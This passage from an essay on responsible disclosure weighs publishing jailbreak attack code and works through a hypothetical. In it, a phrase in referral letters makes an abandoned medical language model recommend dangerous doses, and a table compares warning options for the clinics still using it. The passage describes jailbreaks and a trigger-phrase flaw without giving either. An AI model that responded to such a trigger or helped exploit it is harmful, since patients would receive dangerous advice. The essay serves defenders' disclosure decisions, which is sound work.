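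Publication gave defenders a shared test and showed them that safeguards were weaker than many had assumed. Nobody knows how often criminals used the code, so it is hard to measure what they gained. A full release was easier to justify in 2023, when criminals could get relatively little from a jailbroken model, than in 2026, when such a model might find unknown security holes in a hospital's software.

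Withholding the code in 2023 would probably have delayed a skilled team by only days or weeks, but even that could have been worthwhile if the companies had needed the time to build a filter. For a similar attack today, it would be sensible to release the test requests and a general description first, and the code once the affected developers have a defence that also catches new strings.

### A model that nobody maintains

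Suppose a start-up released a small medical language model for anyone to download and then went out of business. About 1,000 clinics still use it. A researcher finds that a certain phrase in a referral letter makes the model recommend dangerous doses. She has no developer to report this to, and nobody can send a fix to the clinics' copies.

Lent and colleagues recommend making a best effort to find someone anyway, such as the site that hosts the model or the people who wrote the paper about it. They also suggest opening an issue on the model's page. Anyone can usually read these issues, so she should ask only for a private contact and leave out the details. The hosting site could add a warning or remove the download, but that protects only future users. Similarly, when researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge dataset for training image models, its makers took it offline,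 but other organisations had already trained models on it and had to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk.

The best argument for publishing is that nobody has a list of the clinics, so only a public warning could reach them all. Lent and colleagues point out that users can usually switch language models fairly easily, so a warning is useful even without a patch. The clinics are also responsible for their patients, and they can't make a sensible decision about a danger they don't know about.

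Telling only a trusted group would keep the phrase from most attackers. CERT/CC, the hosting site and hospital security teams could privately warn the largest clinics. But small clinics with no security staff would probably not be warned, and the phrase could leak as more people learned it.

The researcher could also say nothing, because few attackers would study an obscure model and publicity would attract them. Lent and colleagues note that the security community has largely rejected this kind of secrecy because it's hard to maintain and makes people feel safer than they are. But the usual objection to secrecy assumes that defenders will use the information well, which depends on how many of them hear about it.

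Suppose a private warning persuades 200 clinics to stop using the model and a public one persuades 600. The table shows the expected number of clinics still using the model when an attacker knows the phrase, assuming the yearly chance stays the same and no more clinics stop using the model.

| Choice | Clinics still using the model | Yearly chance that an attacker learns the phrase | Expected clinics exposed after one year | After five years |
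|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 410 |
| Trusted group only | 800 | 12% | 96 | 378 |
| Public warning without the phrase | 400 | 20% | 80 | 269 |
| Everything published | 400 | 100% | 400 | 400 |

On these assumptions, a public warning without the phrase is the best choice over either period. Silence looks fairly good for a year, but after five years it is slightly worse than publishing everything. The result depends heavily on how many clinics act on the warning. If only 300 acted, the warning would expose 140 clinics in the first year and silence would be better.

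The researcher should therefore start with the trusted group and ask its members to help her reach as many clinics as possible. After a few weeks she should name the model publicly, explain the danger and advise people to stop using it. She should give the phrase only to people who need it to test a replacement or to search their records for earlier attacks.

Her decision would be different if the flaw were a jailbreak, because a public warning wouldn't stop people who run the model to misuse it. She can usually publish the general method, since those people can often retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the method may help those who build later models. If the jailbreak also works on models that companies still maintain, she should tell those companies first. If it gets the model to produce weapon instructions that people couldn't easily find elsewhere, she should tell a government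 body such as the UK's AI Security Institute and never publish the details, since nobody can recall the copies.
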